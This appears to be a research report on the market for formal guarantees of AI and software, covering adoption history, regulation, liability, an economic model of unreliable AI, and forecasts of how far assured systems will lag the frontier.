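Many of the jobs companies now give AI agents combine actions from different rows. An agent that buys office supplies has to compare products, write to sellers and pay. A gatekeeper can guarantee that the agent never spends more than £100 or pays an unapproved account, but not that it will choose good products or tell sellers the truth.

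## Where guarantees are required or paid for

A company whose purchasing agent can spend money has to decide whether a verified £100 limit is worth what it costs. Let n₀ be the number of costly failures it expects per year without the guarantee, n₁ the number with it, L the loss from one failure and C the yearly assurance cost. The guarantee is worth buying if

(n₀ − n₁) · L > C.

Here are two invented cases. A metro operator expects its train-control software to cause one collision in 1,000 years, at a cost of $500 million. If a proof prevents nine in ten such collisions, it saves $450,000 a year on average. A proof that costs $5 million and lasts 30 years costs about $167,000 a year, so the operator should buy it. An online shop sends a million AI-written promotional emails a year, and 10,000 of them contain mistakes that cost $2 each. A verifier can compare prices and dates with a database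 but can't detect misleading text. If it catches half the mistakes, it saves $10,000 a year. If keeping its rules up to date costs $30,000 a year in labor, the shop is better off without it.

L includes only losses the buyer must pay for, so liability law can change the answer even if the technology stays the same. C is the cost of the proof minus the cost of any testing it replaces, so it can be negative.

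### How four industries adopted formal methods

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving things about them. The Paris transport operator RATP turned to them in the 1980s, when it wanted trains on its busiest suburban line to run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. This depended on new speed-control software, and RATP did not trust tests alone to show it was safe, so it also asked for proofs. For the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998, Matra Transport used the B method, in which engineers start from a specification and prove each step on the way to the code. Matra's engineers proved about 27,800 small theorems for 86,000 lines of code and skipped the usual tests of individual modules. Later testing found no bugs in that code.

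Siemens, which took over Matra's business, and Alstom still sell systems built this way. In 2017 Thierry Lecomte and colleagues at ClearSy, which develops the method's main software tool, wrote that one Alstom product ran on about 100 metro lines, or a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control.

Airbus adopted proof largely because testing flight software had become expensive. In 2003 the tool Astrée proved that the A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines of C, could never divide by zero, overflow or make similar runtime errors. On the A380 Airbus also replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs, and it kept using these tools on later aircraft. It still relies on testing to establish that the whole system flies the aircraft properly.

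In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, because five entries were missing from a lookup table. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. This led Intel to hire specialists to prove its arithmetic circuits correct. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that, for the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions, Intel had dropped its usual coverage-driven testing and relied mainly on proof. The work took about 20 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $5 million, or about 1% of the cost of the 1994 bug. Intel still tested most of the rest of the chip by simulation.

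Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, had no such disaster and no regulator to satisfy. According to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), AWS engineers began using formal methods in 2011 because ordinary methods missed design errors in systems that spread data over many machines. They wrote designs in TLA+, a specification language, and had a program explore every state that a small version of the design could reach. In one database, the program found a bug that appeared only after a sequence of 35 steps. This method checks the design and not the code, but it takes far less work than a proof like seL4's.

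Amazon has since used a range of methods that *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) calls formal and semi-formal. Many of them do not prove the software correct. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues) describes checks on the software that stores data for S3, which held over 200 trillion objects at the time. The team wrote a small reference program and automatically compared the real software with it on random sequences of operations.

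Amazon also has the best evidence that assurance can be worth the effort. In *Scaling Correctness*, a podcast from Antithesis, which sells software testing, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker says that early work on correctness speeds up delivery. A more concrete case is the program that checks whether customers' requests are allowed, which runs a billion times a second. Aleks Chakarov and colleagues (2024) spent four years rewriting it in Dafny with a proof that it behaved correctly. The new version ran three times as fast, because the proof let engineers optimise it without fear of breaking something.

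No rule required proofs in any of these four cases. The buyer or maker wanted them for software or circuits that change slowly and run in very many copies. At Matra, Airbus and Intel, the proofs replaced some testing.

### What current rules accept

| Rule | Field | Status of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, level EAL7 | Security products | Required |
| EN 50128 and its successor | Railway software | "Highly recommended" at the two highest safety levels |
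| ISO 26262 | Electronics in cars | Recommended at the two highest of four levels |
| DO-178C with supplement DO-333 | Aircraft software | Accepted in place of some reviews and tests |
| EASA's AI guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Accepted as one kind of evidence |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in cars | Not required |
| US and EU medical device rules | Medical software | Not required |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI | Not required |

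Common Criteria is the exception because buyers choose the assurance level they want. A maker that seeks EAL7, the highest level, must write a formal model of the product's security policy and prove that the design follows it. Very few products have been evaluated at this level.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard since 2011, ranks programs by how bad a failure would be. Under DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, a manufacturer can offer proofs if it justifies their assumptions and shows that the method never accepts a false property, but some tests on the real hardware are still required. Several tools in the 2026 verification competition for neural networks would have trouble meeting the condition on false properties.

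Neural networks fit DO-178C badly because every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and nobody can do this for individual weights. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has therefore written separate guidance on the data, training and testing of networks. The second version, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and lists formal methods as one way to show that a network's output is stable. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied these methods on the network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first rules based on the guidance.

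A carmaker can offer a proof like the one for RSS, but ISO 26262, a voluntary standard, only recommends formal verification. ISO/PAS 8800, which was published in December 2024 and is also voluntary, calls for a safety case, which can rest entirely on data and tests.

Medical regulators mostly want evidence about patients. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices. Many of them interpret scans, and companies can't formally specify a tumour, just as Waymo can't formally specify a cyclist. Companies usually win authorisation by showing that a device performs about as well as one already on the market.

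The EU AI Act applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety parts of regulated products. Providers must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. They must test against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, so the evidence they produce is statistical. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

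In aviation, a company that proves a property of its AI may need to do less testing, but in most fields the proof is an extra cost that no regulator asks for.

### The bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and, like MONITOR, relies on independent organisations for checks. Hashim and colleagues describe tests, audits and licences in these bills, but no requirement for proofs.

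The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, helps to explain why. It would treat a developer's precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. No verifier could check that, because it would need a world model covering everything people might do with the AI.

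The bill doesn't exclude proofs, though. An organisation that wants a licence to assess developers must propose its own benchmarks, technologies and methods, and can lose the licence if new technology makes these obsolete. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it doesn't fix a single testing method in law. Developers must also protect their model weights from theft, and a proof about the software guarding the weights could count as good evidence of that protection. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) mentions only audits, assessments, reports and penalties.

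The other proposals are similar. The sponsors of SAFE promise safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Anthropic's draft law would require testing, publication of the findings, independent evaluation and a security programme, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (New Vision, 2026).

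These bills would create a market for evaluators much sooner than one for proofs. But even evaluators are scarce, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government will have to provide independent assurance at first because no private market for it exists yet. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

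### Liability and cyberattacks

Liability could create more demand for proofs than these testing rules, because it raises L and leaves the company to choose its precautions. SAFE would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A revised EU directive on defective products will cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people won't have to prove negligence.

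Suppose an AI agent's mistakes cost outsiders $10 million a year and the developer now pays for 5% of that. A gatekeeper that prevents half of the harm saves the developer $250,000. If the developer became liable for all of the harm, the same gatekeeper would save it $5 million. But the developer could also respond by buying insurance, adding human reviewers or withdrawing the agent. Where liability depends on negligence, a court might also accept good testing as reasonable care.

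Cyberattacks raise n₀, the expected number of failures. In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded so far that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but if that share stays constant, the number exploited doubles when the total does. A proof that a program never writes outside its memory becomes more valuable when AI agents can search continuously for such a mistake.

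Most victims may not need proofs, however. CyberScoop reported the same month that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI agents, but thought good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Installing updates costs much less than verification. The case for proof is stronger for the few programs that nearly everyone relies on, because one new bug in them can expose millions of fully updated machines.

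Cryptography is the clearest example. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings. Upgrading means replacing a lot of old code, and cryptography developers already use proofs. Chrome and Firefox have for years included cryptographic code that is proven correct. Proofs suit this field because the specification is short and mathematical, the code rarely changes, and the proven versions are about as fast as hand-written ones.

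### Gans's argument about unpredictable errors

People may also demand guarantees because they can't tell which of an AI's answers to trust. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares an AI to a bridge whose pylons are the things it has learned. Its answers between pylons are guesses, which get worse as the span gets longer. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can accept an average of at most 6 metres would be right not to cross, even though the simple average is below that limit.

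Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The user can now cross, but 80% of the distance is still on the longer spans. Similarly, scaling makes errors smaller without making them easier to locate.

In the full model, R is the error a user can tolerate divided by the average error on the tasks they face. It rises when the AI improves and falls when the stakes are higher. Trusting every answer is worth 1 − 1/R per task, where 1 is the value of a perfect answer and 0 is the value of doing without the AI. The user adopts it only if R is at least 1. If the user can see how reliable each answer is, they can use the good ones and ignore the rest. Gans's formulas give these values:

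| R | Without a signal of reliability | With a perfect signal | Gain from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (the user refuses the AI) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

A verifier can provide such a signal where a specification exists, since an answer that passes is safe to use. In the table, the signal becomes almost twice as valuable as an AI improves from an R of 0.5 to 1, because there are more good answers to find. By the time R reaches 4, the signal is worth almost nothing, because the user does nearly as well by trusting every answer. Demand for assured systems then shifts toward uses with higher stakes, where R is still low.

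This is a theory with no data on actual purchases. It also assumes the loss grows steadily with the size of the error, so it may understate the value of ruling out one catastrophic failure. The premise that AI is uneven has good support. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier models match experts on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple.

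The remedy need not be a proof, and the alternatives below are easier to buy than a formal specification. Gans's second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), recommends that companies audit their own mix of tasks and that providers report performance by category. Econlib, an economics site, reads the first paper as showing that businesses need human oversight and testing in their own field.

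### Buyers who do without guarantees

Most buyers of AI seem content without any guarantee. Gans himself observes that organisations increasingly choose systems based on public benchmarks, and that businesses are adopting generative AI unusually fast. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described a November 2026 report by two House committee chairmen on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. The companies, which include Airbnb and DoorDash, chose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairmen consider the models a security risk, so these buyers accepted a possible risk to get a lower price.

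This is what the condition predicts for mistakes that do little harm and that people can correct. It is less clear that buyers are right to go without guarantees when someone else bears the loss, or when failures are so rare that the buyers have never seen one. Intel, for example, thought its testing was good enough until a rare division bug turned up in its Pentium chip in 1994.

Investment is similarly lopsided. Harmonic, which builds AI that writes Lean proofs, raised $120 million in November 2025. In March of that year, OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, over 300 times as much. These sums reflect investors' expectations, not sales, but only an enormous correction would close the gap.

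### Whether the niches are growing

The use of guarantees is growing, mostly in software, but probably shrinking as a share of all AI and software. No reliable figure exists for total spending, so the evidence comes from deployments. Within a few years, proven cryptographic code moved from research projects into browsers with billions of users. Amazon used to check a few designs and now proves the code that authorises its customers' requests. Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries help few users so far, because most servers use processors the proofs don't cover.

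The use of proof in rail and aviation looks stable. Operators keep building automated metro lines and Airbus still uses its proof tools, but neither industry has extended proof much beyond the kinds of components where it was first used. Rules for AI in cars and medicine have added new duties but don't require proof, so they have created little demand for it.

Companies have also started to sell guarantees for the output of general models. Since August 2025 Amazon has offered Automated Reasoning checks, which translate a company's written policy into logic and compare a chatbot's answers with it. An airline could use them to check what its chatbot tells customers about refunds. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99% rather than 100%, because a language model does the translating and sometimes gets it wrong. Amazon hasn't published sales figures for the checks.

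## Turning the record into a forecast

Sales of guarantees depend on what buyers fear as well as on what the technology can do. To forecast the technology, we need a yes-or-no question that someone could later settle.

### A question with a definite answer

By the end of 2028, and again by the end of 2031, will a system whose important outputs all carry machine-checked guarantees be within six months of the best system of any kind? Each of four fields needs its own answer:

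| Field | Test | What the guarantee must cover |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Mathematics | Research-level problems | The theorem that the task asks for |
| (b) Software | New programs and changes to existing ones | What the user wants the code to do, beyond not crashing |
| (c) Control of modelled physical systems | Power grids, drones and the like, in agreed simulators | Safety limits, in every situation the world model allows |
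| (d) Open-ended work | A mix of office, research and personal tasks | Every important claim and action |

Both systems attempt the same unpublished tasks with the same budget, and returning nothing counts as a failure. Somebody other than the assured system must set or approve each specification, because otherwise the assured system could prove something trivial. The lag is the time since any publicly available system first reached the assured system's score.

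The six-month limit is based on how far models with downloadable weights trail the leading ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity. Many companies use open-weight models despite the lag, so an assured system that trailed by six months would be a realistic choice.

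Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, because the model stayed the same and its rivals had already passed it. The question should use the average lag over the last three months of the year, so that release dates don't determine the answer.

Scores for open-ended work will be rough under any scoring rules. The evaluator METR rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and the rest had estimates.

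### The cases and their base rates

The table has one row for each earlier case that allows at least a rough comparison. "None" in the last column means that the system with the symbolic part matched or beat its best rival.

| Role of the symbolic part | Case | Latest comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human knowledge | Speech rules, 1970s | Lost to statistical models | Never caught up |
| Human knowledge | Hand-designed image features, 2012 | 26.2% errors, against 15.3% | Never caught up |
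| Human knowledge | Translation rules | SYSTRAN itself gave them up in 2016 | Never caught up |
| Human knowledge | Chess evaluation | Stockfish dropped it in February 2024 | Over 2 years |
| Human knowledge | Physics in an off-road vehicle model | Matched the best with 1% of the data | None |
| Exact engine | Chess search, 2026 | Strongest program | None |
| Exact engine | Go search, 2017 | Rating of 5185, against 3055 | None |
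| Exact engine | StarCraft II and Dota 2, 2019 | The best systems used no tree search | No rival to measure |
| Exact engine | CLEVR, 2018 | 99.8%, against 98.9% | None |
| Exact engine | ViperGPT on photographs, 2023 | 48.1%, against 49.5% | Fell behind after 2 months |
| Exact engine | Tower of Hanoi robot, 2026 | 95%, against 34% | None |
| Exact engine | Code world models, 2025 | Level or ahead in 9 of 10 games | None |
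| Exact engine | Gemini 3 Pro with code and search, 2025 | 45.8%, against 37.5% | None |
| Checker | Olympiad proofs in Lean, 2026 | 42 points, against 42 | None |
| Checker | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | First proof came in Lean | None |
| Checker | Plans checked by VAL, 2026 | At least 282 tasks, against 245 | None |
| Checker | Waymo's checking layer, 2026 | Most driverless miles | None visible |
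| Checker | PICARD's database queries | 75% in 2021, against 86.6% in 2023 | Not measured |
| Checker | Verified programs, 2026 | 7.8%, against 60–90% | Not measured |
| Proof about the network | Small photos with altered pixels | 35.5% certified, against 73.7% under attack | Over 8 years |
| Proof about the network | ImageNet | 57% clean accuracy, against over 90% | Over 13 years |
| Proof about the network | Language models | Reached the size of GPT-2 | About 7 years, by size |

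Cyc, the geometry program HAGeo, small controllers and gatekeepers for power grids are missing because nobody has compared them directly with an end-to-end rival.

Suppose that each role has a fixed but unknown chance p of keeping a system level with its rivals, and that every value of p is equally likely at the start. After s successes in n cases, the beta-binomial estimate of the chance of success in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For proofs about networks, which had three failures in three cases, this gives 20%, while a plain average would give zero.

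| Role | Level or ahead | Estimate for the next case | 90% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human knowledge | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6–58% |
| Exact engine | 6 of 8 | 70% | 45–90% |
| Checker | 4 of 6 | 63% | 34–87% |
| Proof about the network | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–53% |

The intervals should be even wider because the calculation treats the cases as independent. The Olympiad and Riemann results both depend on Lean and on large models from a few companies. If we count them as one case and exclude Waymo because its checker is partly learned, checkers succeed in two of four cases and the estimate falls to 50%.

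The cases are also famous, and people mostly write about hybrids that win. The Tower of Hanoi robot had to beat only one model, from 2024, and the code world models played against a version of Gemini that is worse than random at chess. Without those two cases, the estimate for engines falls from 70% to 63%.

Most of the successes came without a guarantee, which is a bigger problem for the forecast. Of the 11 systems that were level or ahead, only three had a certificate for each answer: the Olympiad proofs, the Riemann proof and the plans checked by VAL. Stockfish, for example, wins without proving that its moves are best.

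### Converting the cost of a guarantee into months

A simple cost model gives a second estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms and data use it. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and a guarantee multiplies the compute needed for any level of performance by k. On the same budget, the assured system performs as if it had 1/k of the frontier's effective compute. The frontier was at that level L years ago, where g^L = k, so

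L = ln k / ln g.

If k is 10, the lag is about 1.7 years when g is 4 and one year when g is 10. For the same k, the lag is shorter when the frontier moves faster, although the assured system is just as far behind in capability.

Current estimates of g are higher than 4. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for software is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 50, or from 10 to 250 if only the software figure is uncertain.

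| g | Lag if k = 2 | Lag if k = 10 | Largest k within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 20 months | 2 |
| 10 | 4 months | 12 months | 3 |
| 50 | 2 months | 7 months | 7 |
| 250 | 1.5 months | 5 months | 16 |

The last column is the square root of g. On the central estimate, the system will still meet the six-month limit even if a guarantee multiplies the resources the work needs by seven.

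The evidence for the software figure is poor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and the data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, software improved by a factor of only 1.9 a year, and g is about 9. But they tested only small runs and only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

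Growth in training compute, the other factor, may slow too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, g would be 25, and a system that needed ten times the compute would lag by nearly nine months.

Epoch AI also discusses evidence that some improvements work better at larger scale. In one study, replacing an older type of network with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 for a small training run and 26 for a run 30 times as large. If this is common, a system with a fraction of the compute also benefits less from each improvement, so the formula underestimates the lag.

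There are signs that g is rising. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict unseen code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. AI may be speeding up the research, but gw (2026) argues for a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then gained two years of ordinary research progress at once.

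This error is also a poor measure of g by itself. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining error but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

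METR's evidence is more direct. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, its staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, with the estimate falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. If progress has doubled in speed, ln g has also doubled, and every lag in the table halves.

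### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that more compute can always produce the guarantee. The best system for verified programs succeeds about once in 13 attempts. With k at 13 and g at 50, the formula predicts a lag of eight months. But some of those tasks would fail however often the system tried, and some of the programs that pass probably have the wrong specification. Where nobody can write a specification, k is infinite. Even in mathematics, it is hard to establish that the formal version is the same as the original, a problem that Topos Institute (2026) lists first among four open challenges for large-scale autoformalisation.

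People's time doesn't fit the formula either. If experts need h years to review the specifications for each new release, the lag is about

L = ln k / ln g + h.

A three-month human review takes the same time whatever the value of g, so the total lag can never fall below three months. With k at 2, the lag falls from nine months to about five as g rises from 4 to 50, and by then the review accounts for most of it.

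A checker could also improve training, which would lower k. If a guarantee doubles the compute needed to produce an answer, but training against the checker halves the compute needed to reach the same skill, the two effects cancel and there is no lag. A talk abstract, Princeton's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, discusses the hypothesis that reinforcement learning with formal verification could take AI beyond the experts who supplied its training data. So far the evidence for this, such as AlphaProof, comes only from formal proving.

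The assured system's lag also depends on who builds it. When a frontier developer adds the checker to its own best model, as Anthropic did for the Riemann proof, the system starts with no lag. A team that relies on Kimi starts three months behind and, if k is 2 and g is 50, ends up about five months behind. For a team that relies on Amazon Ergo, the model's lag uses up the whole six months before the system proves anything.

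Finally, frontier development might pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to push pretraining error below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but warned that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit that held would give assured systems time to catch up, but a limit on pretraining alone would probably move the competition to reinforcement learning.

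### How earlier predictions turned out

Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning needed a lot of data, handled open-ended inference badly and gave answers that people could not fully trust, so other techniques would have to supplement it. He set no dates or thresholds, so nobody can score his predictions properly. Models have since become much better at inference without changing their basic design, which counts against him. He was right that they would remain untrustworthy without help, and the strongest systems use symbolic tools. Belle and Marcus now call hybrids the most promising path for applications that need trustworthiness, which is easier to defend than the claim that deep learning has a general limit.

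The disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, is much easier to score. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their probabilities that an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in July 2025, so both probabilities were far too low, though Yudkowsky's was closer. If we take 8% and 16% as their forecasts, the squared errors are 0.85 and 0.71, where a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

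Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem under contest conditions, and that forecast did better. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' models solved the same five problems, none harder than what AI could already do. The sixth, which neither solved, was much harder than anything AI had solved before. A year later, AI systems solved all six.

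In the bet, a hybrid's early lead was a good sign that the problem would soon be solved, but it didn't reliably show which method would solve it first. After AlphaGeometry appeared in 2024, a commenter on Christiano's post took it as a sign that Yudkowsky was on track to win. He was, but the gold came from a different kind of system. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language with no tools.

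Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted in 2019 that a computer would match or exceed the best mathematicians at solving problems within a decade, and he later moved the date to 2026. In 2020 he proposed autoformalisation as a path to general AI. His revised date looks very good. Fortune (2026) reports that in July Levent Alpöge released an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem about polynomial maps, and that the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Szegedy was only partly right about the route, because AlphaProof did learn from automatically translated statements, but the general models that did best in 2025 wrote in English. Anyone can verify the counterexample without Lean by calculating that the map sends three different points to the same place.

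In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, The Decoder reported. AAAI (2025) adds that 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic. The survey had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics, but only about 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so the second figure represents about 160 people. Neither question had a deadline, and nobody knows how to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. An Olympiad gold won without tools is evidence against the view that reasoning needs that many symbolic techniques, at least for mathematics. The success of models that run code is evidence for a weaker version of that view.

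Forecasts from 2026 are bolder, especially about mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind hopes that AI and mathematicians will jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030, according to Castelvecchi (2026). *Forward looking*, a blog post, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will write and check research-level proofs better than the median mathematician. The prediction explicitly excludes Lean. OpenAI's October results suggest that the prediction about writing proofs is right, but there is less evidence about checking them.

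*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* comes closest to the question here. It describes an AI that can formally prove or disprove, in a couple of hours, anything a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. In its forecast, such an AI plausibly arrives well before AI can do most other work. That fits the record, since specifications are easiest to write in mathematics.

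### Probabilities for 2028 and 2031

The ranges below are this report's judgement. They start from the base rates and the lag formula, but depend mostly on how often people can write a usable specification.

| Field | Yes by the end of 2028 | Yes by the end of 2031 | Most sensitive to whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mathematics | 80–92% | 85–95% | Developers keep turning written proofs into Lean within months |
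| (b) Software | 8–20% | 15–40% | Users can approve specifications quickly for ordinary programs |
| (c) Control of modelled physical systems | 30–55% | 45–70% | Engineers agree on world models precise enough to be useful |
| (d) Open-ended work | Under 2% | 1–6% | Anyone can specify good answers and actions in everyday language |

The forecast for mathematics is well above the base rate for checkers because the leading developers already use Lean with their best models. More than half of OpenAI's October papers came without a complete formal proof, but the six-month rule allows the formal version to come later. The main risks are the resources that very long proofs require and new fields whose definitions take experts months to read.

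The range for software is low because the question covers all software, including payroll systems and user interfaces. If it covered only programs with a published standard or an older version to match, 50–75% by 2028 would be more reasonable. Proofs are becoming easier to produce so quickly that they will probably not be the obstacle for either kind of program.

Control is the hardest to judge, because hardly anyone has run the comparison and ARIA dropped its planned demonstrations in physical systems. A gatekeeper doesn't have to verify the network, which helps a lot. But cautious limits reduce performance, and control may improve more slowly than language models. If g is only 2 in this field, even doubling the cost means a one-year lag. Rules that required proofs for power grids would at least give companies a reason to build and test such systems.

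In open-ended work, a system fails if even one important claim lacks a proof. An AI that estimates the risk of each action, as Bengio plans, might be very useful, but its estimates wouldn't count as machine-checked guarantees. The small probability for 2031 mostly reflects the chance that someone invents a new way to write specifications.

Automated AI research could change all four estimates. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up at Anthropic from continuing over the next year, and Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027. Faster research would reduce the effort proofs require and shorten the lag that any given amount of effort causes, so it should help in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in control. It could raise or lower the estimate for software. If people still have to approve every specification,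 the frontier will get further ahead during each week of review. If users accept approval from a separate AI reviewer, the probability for 2031 could go well above 40%. That would meet the terms of the question, but users would be trusting the reviewer's judgement about what they wanted.
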